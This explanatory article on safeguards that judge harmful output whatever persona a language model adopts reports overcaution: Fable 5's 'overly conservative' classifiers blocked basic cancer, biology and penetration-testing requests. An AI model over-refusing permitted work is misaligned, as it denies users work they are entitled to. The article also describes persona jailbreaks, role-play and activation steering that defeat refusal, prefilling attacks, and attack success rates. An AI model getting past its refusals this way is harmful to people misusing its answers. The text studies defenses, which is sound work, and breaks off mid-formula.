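# Persona-agnostic safeguards against elicited harmful behavior

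## Why guard against harmful output whichever persona produces it?

Persona-agnostic safeguards are defenses for language models that examine a request, an answer or the model's internal activity and judge whether it is harmful, regardless of the character the model is playing. They supplement the older approach of training the model to decline harmful requests. A well-known weakness of that approach is that a model may comply when it plays a different character. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, would ordinarily refuse to explain how to make methamphetamine. In *Scalable and Transferable Black-Box Jailbreaks for Language Models via Persona Modulation*, Shah, Feuillade–Montixi and colleagues (2023) got an explanation by first having the model play a character willing to give one, and they blacked out the key details before publishing. The persona changed whether the model answered, but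 the network and its knowledge of chemistry were the same.

A model's persona is the character it speaks as, whether that is the polite default assistant or a role that a prompt sets up. A jailbreak is a prompting strategy that gets a model to give help its developer trained or configured it to refuse. Elicited behavior is a broader term that covers anything a model does only because someone designed a prompt to produce it.

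### How a model comes to have a character that refuses

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every token that could come next. A program then picks one, appends it and runs the model again. In each run, every layer of the network computes a list of numbers for each token, called activations or internal representations. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta that researchers often use for this work, has 32 layers, and each computes 4,096 of these numbers per token. Anyone who runs the model on their own machine can read the numbers and change them partway through the computation.

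In pretraining, the network learns to predict the next token across a huge amount of human writing. To do this well, it must predict the words of many kinds of people, including villains in novels, forum posters and chemistry teachers. Post-training then adjusts the network on dialogues between a user and an "Assistant" until the Assistant's responses are helpful and harmless. This stage includes refusal training, in which developers reward responses where the Assistant declines a harmful request.

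On the view that Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, set out, post-training picks one character from the many that the network can already play, and refines it. They are unsure how complete an account this is, but there is some direct support for it. In the experiments of *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026), activation patterns for character traits, extracted early in pretraining, still shifted the behavior of the finished assistant. If that is right, refusal training produces an Assistant who refuses and leaves the other characters more or less where they were. (Developers also build helpful-only models, which they train to be helpful without training them to refuse. These serve as the unguarded baseline in tests.)

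### Role-play as a way around refusal

Users learned early that asking a chatbot to play a character could get around its safeguards. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Anything Now*, collected 15,140 prompts that people had shared on Reddit, Discord and prompt-trading websites between December 2022 and December 2023, and identified 1,405 of them as jailbreaks. The paper is named after a character that many users asked ChatGPT to play. *Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering* (2023) sorted early jailbreak prompts into three types and found that "pretending" was the most common.

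Five of the prompts that Shen and colleagues tested worked 95% of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the earliest of the five had been online for more than 240 days. The test questions covered 13 scenarios that OpenAI's usage policy then forbade, including political lobbying and legal opinions, which means many of the successes were not dangerous. After OpenAI released an update in November 2023, about 71% of the prompts worked less than a tenth of the time. But the update was easy to get around, since changing a tenth of the words in the most effective prompts raised their success rate from 48% to 86%.

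Shah and colleagues automated this approach. For each of 43 categories of forbidden content, they had GPT-4 itself invent characters who would be willing to help, then write the prompts to set up those characters. GPT-4 gave harmful answers 0.23% of the time without a character and 42.48% of the time with one. The same prompts raised the rate from 0.23% to 35.92% for Vicuna-33B, an open model, and from 1.40% to 61.03% for Anthropic's Claude 2. Producing 45 answers in a category cost less than three dollars. These rates are probably too low, because the automatic grader missed about a third of the harmful answers that human readers caught.

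### How far refusal depends on the persona

The models in those experiments are long obsolete, but newer models show the same effect. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) put harmful questions to three open models of 27 to 70 billion parameters. The models gave harmful answers 0.5% to 4.5% of the time when asked directly, and 65.3% to 88.5% of the time when a persona jailbreak preceded the question. The researchers also averaged each model's activations while it played each of hundreds of roles, and found that the roles differed most in how closely they resembled the default Assistant. Shifting the activations toward the Assistant end of that range reduced the rate of harmful answers.

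Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, tried the opposite push. They averaged Llama-3.1-8B's activations under instructions to be compliant, subtracted the average under contrary instructions, and so obtained a vector $v$ for a compliant persona. Adding a multiple of it at layer 20,

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha v,$$

lowered the refusal rate on 313 forbidden prompts from 97.4% to 1.6%. Removing whatever lay along $v$ two layers later brought refusal back to 85.9%, while removing a random direction there left it at 1.6%. (Their headline figure for recovery, 96.8%, comes from removing the vector at the same layer where they had just added it, which is close to undoing the addition.) The result needs some discounting. More than half of the altered model's outputs were incoherent, only 42% were real answers to the forbidden prompts, and in the second model,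 Qwen2.5-7B, refusal fell less far, from 69.0% to 31.9%. An attacker with only a chat window can't edit activations, either.

*The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (Chowdhury, Chang and Li, 2026) studies ordinary prompts. In four open models, role-play lowered refusal rates from between 41.0% and 99.4% to between 0% and 10.4%. The researchers paired each harmful request with a harmless one of the same topic and form, then measured how much the model's activations differed between the two. Where role-play had defeated refusal, the difference along its usual direction kept 75% to 80% of its usual strength at the words of the request, but only 9% to 14% at the tokens just before the answer. The information that a request is harmful is therefore still present in the network but has much less effect on what the model writes next. This is encouraging for efforts to build a detector that works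 regardless of persona.

The same experiments complicate the idea that a new character simply displaces the Assistant. Chowdhury and colleagues split each role-play prompt into a persona, a scenario and instructions about the answer. Adding the persona to the other two raised harmful compliance by 12.4 percentage points. Adding the scenario to the instructions alone raised it by 38.4 points, and adding the instructions to the scenario alone raised it by 53.7. The term "persona jailbreak" is therefore partly a misnomer, because much of the effect comes from the scenario and the instructions.

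Personas can also lower or raise refusal rates when they aren't part of an attack. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) replicated a classic psychology experiment on favoritism between groups and found that assigning either of two personas sharply reduced refusals, even without any jailbreak attempt. *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026) reports that a "Safety Monitor" persona raised the refusal rate for attacks in one benchmark from 53.2% to 70.9%.

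Holding the model in its proper character helps, but it does not prevent all harmful output. Lu and colleagues tested a version of this by clamping the activations so that they could not stray too far from the Assistant end of the scale. This removed nearly 60% of the harmful answers without hurting performance on standard tests, but about two in five remained. Distance from the Assistant is also a rough proxy for danger. The roles "angel" and "demon" lie about equally far from it, yet the demon gives more harmful answers.

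Some jailbreaks don't involve a character at all. Optimization methods can find near-gibberish strings that make a model comply, and Marks and colleagues think these strings exploit faults in the network while leaving the Assistant nominally in place. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) found in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* that writing the first words of the model's answer for it raised harmful compliance in a refusal-trained Llama-3-8B from 12.4% to 84.9%.

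### The argument for ignoring the speaker

The case for judging the content and disregarding the character can be put in four steps:

- Premise 1: The danger of a text lies in what it lets a reader do.
- Premise 2: What a text lets a reader do does not depend on which character wrote it.
- Premise 3: Whoever wants to misuse a model writes the prompt, and so chooses the character.
- Conclusion: A safety assessment has to count elicited behavior, whether or not it shows what the model is "really" like, and a safeguard against misuse should give the same verdict on the same content under every persona.

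It is hard to dispute that the same text is equally harmful whichever persona produces it. A chemical recipe works or fails regardless of whether a kindly teacher or a cartoon villain recites it. Changing the persona can change what the text says and how good it is, and the incoherent outputs that Zhong and Li counted would help nobody. These differences are a reason to examine the text itself. Doing so also protects harmless fiction, because a safeguard that examines the text has no reason to intervene when a villain's monologue contains nothing usable.

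The claim that danger lies in what a text enables is easier to challenge, because it fits weapons and break-in tools much better than it fits abuse. The persona prompts of Shah and colleagues succeeded most often at promoting xenophobia (96% of the time across the three models), but a bigot's speech in a novel is different from the same speech delivered by a company's help desk. Lu and colleagues describe a long conversation in which Llama 3.3 70B drifted out of its usual character and encouraged suicidal thoughts in a simulated user in distress. The harm there depended on the user's relationship with the speaker, so the persona was part of the danger. The argument applies fully only to content that is dangerous as information.

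The case for guarding against harmful output from any persona has no premise about a model's dispositions, so it stands even if elicited text reveals nothing about them. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, give the best grounds for thinking that it reveals nothing. They argue that a base model, fresh from pretraining, has no authentic voice of its own, that it is "role-play all the way down", and that a jailbreak which produces threats or abuse has not revealed an entity with an agenda. They leave open how far this applies to models after post-training, but the case for safeguards holds even if it applies fully. They make much the same point themselves, noting that when a system can send email or access a bank account, its role-played actions have real consequences, and fraud harms its victim even if the fraudster was only a role.

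The complaint does show that a jailbreak's success rate is a poor guide to what a model does when nobody is provoking it. A company deciding whether to let an AI agent work unsupervised on its servers needs other evidence. The danger of a jailbreak also depends on how much effort it takes. A misuser can choose the character only if they can find a prompt that works, and a jailbreak that takes a team of experts several weeks is less dangerous than one that sits on a public website for 240 days.

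A harder objection is that a leak adds no danger if the same answer is in a library or comes from a rival's model. This came up in June 2026, when the US government restricted Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 three days after its release. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) explains that the order barred foreign nationals, so the company had to switch the model off for everyone. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*, the reported cause was a jailbreak Amazon discovered that got the model to search for software vulnerabilities. Anthropic called the jailbreak "narrow" and said that it gave no more help with malicious activity than other public models did.

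This argument is correct about how much danger a leak adds, and an honest assessment should make the comparison. But it has nothing to do with personas, since it would excuse the default Assistant just as well. It is also weaker when a model patiently answers many questions than when it reveals a single fact. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, which describes a safeguard Anthropic built against help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) list what a non-expert would need from a model for it to make a serious difference. The model would have to be reliable, because the non-expert can't check its claims, and it would have to give detailed, specific answers to the great majority of the questions that come up along the way. Scattered public sources rarely offer all of that at once.

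Using rival models as the yardstick also lets the least careful developer set the standard for all, since every developer may then leak whatever another already leaks. The Fable 5 affair didn't settle whether this yardstick is acceptable. The government lifted its controls on June 30, after Anthropic had worked with it on a system to detect and block jailbreak attempts. Anthropic has since published a draft scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks.

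### Where a safeguard can act, and how to score it

A safeguard that is to ignore the speaker needs something other than the speaker to examine. There are four candidates.

| Point of action | Safeguard | What it works on | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Input classifier, a separate model that scores the request for harm | The request, before any answer exists | Cannot see what the model will write |
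| Answer | Output classifier, a separate model that scores the answer | The answer, often while the model is still writing it | Cannot see a prompt that gives innocent-looking words a second meaning |
| Whole exchange | Exchange classifier | The answer together with the prompt that led to it | Has more text to process for each verdict |
| Activations | Linear probe, a weighted sum of activations that predicts a label such as "harmful"; circuit breaker, which interrupts harmful generation from inside | The numbers the model computes anyway | Needs a pattern that holds steady from one prompt to the next |

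Zou and colleagues make the boldest claim for acting on a model's activations. They argue that the same internal representation produces a harmful answer whatever attack elicited it, so a defense that targets the representation (theirs is a form of fine-tuning called representation rerouting) need not anticipate the attack. This is a hypothesis, as is the idea that a classifier will resist a role-play that works on the model, since the classifier is often a language model too. External filters can also perform poorly. When Shen and colleagues tested three of them in 2023, the best, OpenAI's own moderation service, lowered the success rate of jailbreaks by only 9 percentage points.

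Studies usually measure such failures by the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that they grade as obtaining a harmful answer. The rate depends heavily on the attack. When Zou and colleagues supplied the opening words of the Llama-3-8B model's answer, the attack succeeded 84.9% of the time, while handwritten jailbreaks succeeded against the same model only 8.3% of the time. Repeated attempts also raise the chance of success. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $n$ tries is $1-(1-p)^n$. At $p = 2\%$, the chance of at least one success in a hundred tries is 87%.

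One harmful answer is far from enough to build a weapon, so many evaluators look for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works on most harmful queries in a domain. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies likens it to a recipe for repeatedly getting accurate harmful information, and contrasts this with getting a model to say something toxic once. The threshold for success varies by study. In their main test, Sharma and colleagues required answers to all ten forbidden questions, with at least half the detail an unrestricted model would give. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research group FAR.AI, ranks models by what it would cost an attacker to find a reliable jailbreak.

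These figures mean little without the false-positive rate, the share of harmless exchanges that a safeguard blocks, because a filter that blocks everything has an attack success rate of zero. Nearly all traffic is harmless, so even a low false-positive rate can mean that most blocked exchanges are harmless. Suppose that one exchange in 10,000 is harmful, and that a classifier catches 95% of those while wrongly blocking 0.5% of the rest. In a million exchanges, it will block 95 harmful ones and about 5,000 harmless ones. Most classifiers produce a score, and the developer chooses the score at which to block. Changing that threshold to block fewer harmless exchanges also lets more harmful ones through.

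## How do input and output classifiers decide what to block?

Input and output classifiers assign a score to a text, and the developer decides beforehand what the system will do when the score is too high. The input classifier scores the user's prompt before the main model responds. If the score is below the threshold, the main model starts to answer, and the output classifier scores the answer, often several times as it is being written. If a score crosses the output classifier's threshold partway through, the system cuts the answer off.

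Classifiers may read more than the user's last message. Anthropic's classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, web search results and stored memory, according to *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, a help page for Claude Fable 5 and its successors. A search result the user never saw can therefore trigger a block.

A system can respond to a high score without refusing the request. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that Anthropic sorts cybersecurity prompts into ones to allow, monitor or block. OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to select content for a slower model to examine, sometimes after the user has the answer. A system can also pass the request to a weaker model, as Anthropic has done with some Fable requests since June 2026.

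The classifier takes no part in the conversation at any of these steps. It scores a prompt that casts the main model as a villain as it would any other text.

### Word lists, prompted models and guard models

The simplest classifier is a list of forbidden words. It takes very little compute to run, and anyone can see why it blocked a message. But a list that includes "kill" will block a programmer's question about how to kill a frozen process, and it will miss a request for a nerve agent that describes the substance without naming it. It also can't distinguish a question about treating a poisoning from a question about causing one.

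A language model can consider the whole passage. The quickest way to use one is to give a general-purpose model a written policy and ask whether a text violates it. This needs no training data, and the developer can change the policy in an afternoon.

A guard model is a language model fine-tuned to classify inputs and outputs. Meta released the best-known early one, Llama Guard, in 2023. It was a version of Llama 2 that labeled prompts and answers as safe or unsafe according to a list of harm categories. Many later guard models learn a fixed list during training, but different products need to block different things. Mistral AI's *Introducing Shieldstral* gives the example of content that is fine in a cybersecurity research tool and harmful on a mental-health platform. A guard model with a fixed list would have to be retrained to serve both.

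Shieldstral, which the French company Mistral released in August 2026, takes the policy as part of its input instead. Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Shieldstral*, describe an input with three parts: an instruction that sets the context and the strictness, a yes-or-no question such as "Does this content promote violence?", and the document to judge. The software reads only the model's raw scores for "yes" and "no" as the next token and combines them:

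$$s = \frac{e^{z_{\text{yes}}}}{e^{z_{\text{yes}}} + e^{z_{\text{no}}}}$$

The result $s$ lies between 0 and 1. It is 0.5 when the two raw scores are equal and about 0.88 when "yes" leads by 2. The standard setting flags anything above 0.5. The model is fast because it generates only one token per verdict, and it fits on one 16-gigabyte graphics processor.

Calvi and colleagues put most of their work into the training data. They assembled about 54 million examples, largely from public datasets with differing definitions of harm, and used another language model to remove examples with doubtful labels. They also paired the same text with different questions. For instance, a message encouraging arson appears once with a question about physical violence, where the right answer is "yes", and once with a question about a related kind of harm, where it is "no". This teaches the model to apply the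 policy it is given, when it might otherwise learn only to recognize texts that are bad in general.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025 in versions of 20 and 120 billion parameters, also reads the developer's policy each time. But it writes out its reasoning before giving a label. This takes longer and costs more, though it lets the developer read an explanation. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends the model for subtle kinds of harm, for developers with too few examples to train their own classifier, and for uses where speed matters less than a good explanation.

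How much fine-tuning adds to plain prompting depends on the test. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) includes an internal test in which a model judges each text under several policies at once and scores only if every label is right. The larger guard model got every label right for 46.3% of texts, compared with 32.5% for the general-purpose model it was fine-tuned from. Even a fairly accurate model can score low under this rule. If there were five policies, a model that was right 86% of the time on each, independently, would get all five right only 47% of the time. On two public test sets, fine-tuning added only 2.5 and 2.6 percentage points. GPT-5, a much stronger general-purpose model, did slightly better than the guard model on one of these sets using only a prompt.

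A good general model given a clear policy already classifies content fairly well, so the main advantage of a guard model is that it can be smaller and cheaper. Training a dedicated classifier still helps when there is enough labeled data. OpenAI reports that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of well-labeled examples can outperform gpt-oss-safeguard.

### How accurate the guard models are

Researchers usually summarize a guard model's accuracy with a number called F1. It combines precision $P$, the share of flagged texts that really are harmful, with recall $R$, the share of harmful texts that the model flags:

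$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

The table gives F1 scores in percent from *Shieldstral 1.0 3B*, Mistral AI's release page for the model. WildGuardTest is an English collection of prompts and answers, and ToxicChat consists of messages real users sent to an open-source chatbot.

| Guard model | Parameters | Takes a new policy without retraining | WildGuardTest prompts | ToxicChat prompts | WildGuardTest answers |
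|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shieldstral (Mistral) | 3 billion | Yes | 88.1 | 84.1 | 80.4 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b (OpenAI) | 20 billion | Yes | 87.3 | 79.8 | 80.7 |
| Qwen3Guard-8B (Alibaba) | 8 billion | No | 88.2 | 75.6 | 79.6 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety (Nvidia) | 4 billion | Yes | 84.4 | 72.2 | 77.6 |
| Llama Guard 4 (Meta) | 12 billion | No | 74.3 | 51.0 | 66.8 |
| ShieldGemma (Google) | 9 billion | Yes | 46.0 | 62.4 | 34.5 |

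Mistral made these measurements itself and has an interest in the outcome. OpenAI had already tested gpt-oss-safeguard-20b on two of the same collections. It found 79.9% on ToxicChat, where Mistral found 79.8%, and 82.9% on its own moderation set, where Mistral found 84.0%. Mistral's numbers therefore look fair, at least for that rival. Shieldstral and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b both average 84.9% across all the text tests. On policies unlike those in Shieldstral's training data, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, the larger model, leads by 94.1% to 91.3%.

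The smallest classifier in the table is among the best, so a larger one doesn't necessarily score higher. Scores also vary with the test. Llama Guard 4 reaches 97.9% on prompts from another collection, HarmBench, but only 51.0% on ToxicChat. All six classifiers score 7 to 12 points lower on WildGuardTest's answers than on its prompts, which is a weakness in a safeguard meant to judge what a model writes, whatever persona it adopts.

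F1 can hide which kind of mistake a model makes. An early version of Shieldstral, trained only on public data, had 90.8% precision and 46.0% recall on one validation set. It was usually right when it flagged something, but it missed more than half of the harmful texts. After Calvi and colleagues added their generated examples, recall rose to 95.0% and precision fell to 75.9%. F1 rose from 61.1% to 84.4%, but the change might not have suited a company whose users were already complaining about wrongful blocks.

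A classifier with a respectable F1 score can still make more errors than any company could accept. If half the texts in a test set are harmful and a classifier makes equally many mistakes in both directions, an F1 of 85% means that it misses 15% of the harmful texts and flags 15% of the harmless ones. It would then wrongly block about 150,000 of every million harmless exchanges. The rate would probably be lower in real traffic, because test sets are full of borderline cases and most people ask about ordinary things like recipes or spreadsheets. A developer can also reduce wrongful blocking by raising the threshold. Even so, F1 scores are useful mainly for comparing guard models, and are a poor guide to how many customers each would wrongly block.

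They are also a poor guide to how classifiers handle determined attackers. Mistral AI warns that Shieldstral is less reliable on encoded or transliterated text and very long documents. In one test, OpenAI checked whether a user message could trick a model into writing a phrase that the system message had told it to withhold. gpt-oss-safeguard-20b resisted in 51.2% of cases, compared with 63.9% for the general-purpose model it was built from. This was a chat test, and OpenAI doesn't recommend the guard model for chat. But a guard model has to read text written by attackers, so weak resistance to instructions in that text is a concern.

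### Where to set the threshold

Harmful exchanges may be much rarer than the 1 in 10,000 assumed earlier. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that only 10 of a chatbot's 1,000,000 exchanges are harmful, and its classifier catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 0.05% of the rest. On average, it will flag 9.5 harmful exchanges and 500 harmless ones, so about 500 of roughly 510 flags will be false.

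If the false-positive rate is 0.38% and everything else stays the same, the classifier still catches 9.5 harmful exchanges, but false flags rise to about 3,800. Only one flag in 400 is then correct, down from one in 54.

If $\pi$ is the share of exchanges that are harmful, $r$ the share of those that the classifier catches and $f$ its false-positive rate, the share of flags that are correct is

$$\frac{r\pi}{r\pi + f(1-\pi)} \approx \frac{r\pi}{f} \quad \text{when } \pi \text{ is much smaller than } f.$$

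When a harm is very rare, halving the false-positive rate nearly doubles the share of flagged exchanges that are actually harmful, while catching every harmful exchange instead of 95% of them hardly changes it. The reliability of a flag therefore depends largely on the false-positive rate.

Whether 500 false flags are too many depends on what the system does with them. If each flag closes the user's account, the company shuts out 500 innocent people to catch nine or ten guilty ones. If each flag goes to a human reviewer, 510 cases per million exchanges may be manageable, while 3,810 would take more than seven times the staff. If a flag only means that a slightly weaker model answers, most of the 500 users won't mind much.

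False flags also fall unevenly across users. Suppose that 2,000 of the million exchanges come from microbiologists, and that all 500 false flags land on them because their questions resemble the forbidden ones. The overall false-positive rate is still 0.05%, but the microbiologists lose a quarter of their exchanges, which could make the product close to useless for them.

### What Fable 5's safeguards cost its users

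Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, with classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for distillation, which means copying a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. When a classifier fired, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead and the user saw a notice. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

Biologists and chemists had a very different experience, because most requests in their fields went to the older model. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* describes a swift backlash from AI researchers. Business Insider's *Anthropic Claude Fable 5 Safeguards Block Requests on Cybersecurity* (2026) showed Claude switching to the weaker model when asked basic questions about cancer. Anthropic didn't dispute that the safeguards were too broad. Its spokesperson told Business Insider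 that the company had thought it necessary to be "overly conservative", and Anthropic later acknowledged that many users had complained.

*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains why Anthropic released Fable 5 with almost all of biology blocked. The company's assessments suggested that the model could give a malicious actor abilities they could find nowhere else. Dangerous work in biology can also look just like medicine. Making a live vaccine means growing the pathogen it protects against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came out of research on toxic components of snake venom. A capable attacker can therefore pass off dangerous work as medical research. Building a more discerning classifier would have delayed the model for everyone by weeks or months, so Anthropic released it with the broad block and began narrowing the block afterward.

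Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately has its classifiers block many requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a "safety margin". A jailbreak that only just gets past the classifier will then produce an answer from within this margin, which is unlikely to help in an attack. Anthropic says the jailbreak that Amazon's researchers found in June was of this kind. The reasoning holds for narrow jailbreaks like that one, but a universal jailbreak would also give an attacker access to the harmful material that the margin is meant to protect.

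The margin inconveniences ordinary programmers. To satisfy the government after Amazon's report, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The company says it also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. If the jailbreak gave no more help than other public models did, as Anthropic maintained, users were interrupted more often to block something that added little danger.

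In August, Anthropic made the biology safeguards less strict. It rewrote the constitution, the written rules behind the classifier's training data, to describe harmless uses in detail, and then retrained the classifier. In its tests, Fable handed over about 85% fewer biology requests. Unlike raising the threshold, improving the rules can in principle reduce false positives without increasing misses. Anthropic says it verified that the new classifier would still "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research, but this leaves unclear how much more it misses than the old one.

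Patients, students and doctors benefited most. Virology, toxicology and molecular design remained blocked, and Anthropic says that Fable isn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. Security professionals are in a similar position. Anthropic tells them on its help page to expect frequent model switches, even though Fable can do routine security work. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* lists penetration testing among the tasks that may trigger a switch to Opus 4.8 from Opus 5 and 5.5, which are less powerful than Fable. Companies regularly pay penetration testers to attack their systems and find the weak points.

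Anthropic describes a false positive as a classifier firing on content outside the scope it was built to cover. A virologist's legitimate question about virology is within that scope, so blocking it isn't a false positive under this definition, even though the virologist doesn't get Fable's answer. A false-positive rate measured against the developer's own rules can therefore understate what legitimate users lose.

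### Handing the request to a weaker model

Anthropic argues that an answer from Opus is a much better experience than a refusal, which is surely true for someone who wants to understand a lab result. Answering with Opus also makes a low threshold easier to defend, since a user whose request is flagged by mistake still gets an answer, though a somewhat worse one.

The arrangement is safe only to the extent that the danger comes from what the stronger model can do and the weaker one, Opus 4.8, can't. If Opus 4.8 is already available to everyone, a malicious user gains nothing new from its answer. For requests that even Opus shouldn't answer, Anthropic relies instead on Opus's own safeguards.

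By late 2026 the routing had become more elaborate. On Fable 5.2, flagged requests about offensive cybersecurity go to Opus 4.8, while those about biology, or about a few tasks in building advanced AI models, go to the newer Opus 5. Attempts to extract the model's hidden reasoning get no answer from any model. After a switch, the conversation stays with Opus until the user changes it back. Switching back may set off the same classifier again, because the flagged message is still in the conversation. Companies that use the model through Anthropic's API get no automatic switch unless they set one up.

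Telling users about the switch is honest, but it also helps attackers who are testing different wordings, because it shows them when the classifier has fired. In response, Anthropic has charged users since the fall for prompts that its biology, distillation and AI-development classifiers block before the model generates any output. The company says these classifiers have the fewest false positives. The charge won't deter a patient individual. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists a price of $8 per million input tokens, so a thousand blocked prompts of a thousand tokens each would cost about $8. The charge makes more of a difference against automated attacks with millions of attempts, but it also means that an innocent researcher occasionally pays for a question that Fable didn't answer.

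The safeguards now seem to reduce performance only slightly for most scientific work. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* compares Fable 5.2 with Mythos 5.2, which is the same model with fewer safeguards. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific research tasks, Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos 75.3%, and Anthropic attributes the difference to tasks where the safeguards were triggered. But for protein design, which is closer to the work the safeguards are meant to block, Anthropic reports a score only for Mythos (85.1%).

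### Access for vetted professionals

Claiming to be a toxicologist in a prompt doesn't prove that the user is one, because a poisoner can type the same sentence. The claim is no better evidence than a persona assigned to the model, since the same person controls both. For a safeguard to treat professionals differently, the developer has to find out who they are some other way.

Anthropic lifts some safeguards for selected users through application programs. In April 2026, it gave the first Mythos model to a small group of organizations that secure important software, through Project Glasswing. When it launched Fable in June, it gave the same partners Mythos 5, which is Fable with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted. For biologists, it planned a version with the biology and chemistry safeguards removed but the cybersecurity ones kept. A practical advantage of a classifier outside the model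 is that the company can turn it off for one customer and one subject, while a refusal trained into the model applies to everybody.

The programs have since grown. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) announced three levels of access on October 6, with less blocking for security teams that qualify. Anthropic also acknowledges there that the safeguards on its generally available models "block most cyber work". A Life Sciences Verification Program offers researchers Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with more permissive biology safeguards. Since November, both programs have also offered access to Mythos 5.2.

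Vetting still burdens legitimate users, who have to prove who they are and wait for a decision. By default, Anthropic also keeps Mythos users' data for 30 days to monitor for misuse. The programs suit a hospital or a security firm better than a student, a hobbyist or a researcher between jobs. They also create a new target, because an attacker who steals a vetted customer's login gets access to a model with fewer classifiers. Vetting is still useful because no classifier threshold can separate harmful requests from valuable ones when both use the same words.

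## How are Constitutional Classifiers trained, and did they withstand red-teaming?

Guard models such as Shieldstral learn mostly from existing collections of harmful and harmless text. For its Constitutional Classifiers, Anthropic instead wrote rules for what to block and what to allow, and had a language model generate training examples from them. To cover a new threat, a developer can edit the rules and generate new data. Sharma and colleagues described the method in January 2025, after a two-month bug bounty that offered outsiders money for finding flaws. No one in the bounty found a universal jailbreak, but someone did during a public demonstration in February 2025.

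### From written rules to training data

The constitution consists of two lists, one of harmful content and one of harmless content. Sharma and colleagues published the one for chemical weapons in full. Its harmful list covers acquiring, producing, formulating and weaponizing any Schedule 1 chemical, the group that the Chemical Weapons Convention controls most strictly, as well as getting around export controls and suppliers' checks. The harmless list is much longer. It includes perfume, batteries and high-school lab work, but also counterfeiting money and planning an assassination, because "harmless" here only means outside what this classifier is meant to block. Some entries share words with the harmful list, such as purifying natural gas or developing release systems for a computer program, presumably to keep the classifier from flagging text just because it contains "purify" or "release".

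The harmless list also helps to catch attacks. Adding it improved robustness by more than 40%, even though the classifiers without it still trained on a fixed pool of ordinary harmless text. The list helps because developers set the blocking threshold to limit how often harmless content is blocked. If a classifier confuses school chemistry with weapons chemistry, the threshold has to be very high, which lets more attacks through.

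*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), from Astroware AI, takes this idea further in an input classifier whose weights anyone can download. Its constitution has 2,940 subcategories, and every harmful one is paired with a harmless one that keeps the topic and alarming vocabulary but changes what the user wants. The smaller version has only 0.8 billion parameters and averages an F1 of 90.9% on seven public tests. So the method works outside Anthropic, at least on benchmarks, which are much easier than a bug bounty.

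Once the rules exist, a helpful-only model writes queries in every category, then writes both harmful and harmless answers to each query. Another model removes accidental refusals, which would otherwise be labeled harmful in the training data.

The next step is augmentation, which means rewriting each example in many ways while keeping its meaning and label. The researchers translated and paraphrased the texts, varied the system prompt (the standing instructions that set up the model's role), rewrote requests in the style of known jailbreaks, and combined these changes. This part of the training bears most directly on personas. A request for a nerve agent keeps the label "harmful" under a new system prompt or inside a known jailbreak, so the classifier learns to label the request the same way however it is presented. More kinds of rewriting generally made the classifiers more robust.

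A helpful-only model also generates new attacks, which is called automated red-teaming. It starts from descriptions of known jailbreak techniques, outlines a long conversation in stages, and fills in each stage. At first, many of these attacks produced harmful answers that didn't address the original question, and training on them made the classifiers worse. The researchers therefore kept only attacks whose answers overlapped enough with what a helpful-only model writes when asked the question directly. They balanced these with about as many harmless questions on dangerous subjects, such as whether international law bans chemical weapons. Together, these made up less than 2% of the training data. A later version left out both, because the harmless questions were so close to the forbidden categories that they made the line between allowed and forbidden content less clear.

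The last ingredient is a large pool of ordinary harmless text, which Anthropic collected from contractors and not from its users' conversations.

All of this data is used to fine-tune a language model. Fine-tuning worked best when it started from a base model, which has only been pretrained. Models already trained to be harmless did worse, probably because their earlier training affected what they classified as harmful. For example, such a model might classify any discussion of explosives as harmful, even though the constitution restricts only explosives used in chemical weapons.

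The input classifier works much like Shieldstral. A template describes the task, includes the whole conversation, and ends partway through a sentence about whether the dialogue was harmful. The classifier's prediction of how that sentence continues is its verdict. The template includes a warning about harmful requests disguised as fictional role-play. It also has an instruction to flag any attempt to teach the main model a cipher, whatever the cipher is for, because the main model could then answer in code and the output classifier would see only the coded answer.

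### Scoring an answer while the model writes it

Anthropic's output classifier produces a new score after every token of the answer. It is a language model with one extra component, a weighted sum that turns its activations into a number between 0 and 1.

During training, each answer has a single label $y$, which is 1 if the complete answer is harmful and 0 if it isn't. Sharma and colleagues trained the classifier to predict that label from every prefix of the answer. With $p_k$ for the score after $k$ tokens and $T$ for the length of the answer, the loss that training tries to minimize is

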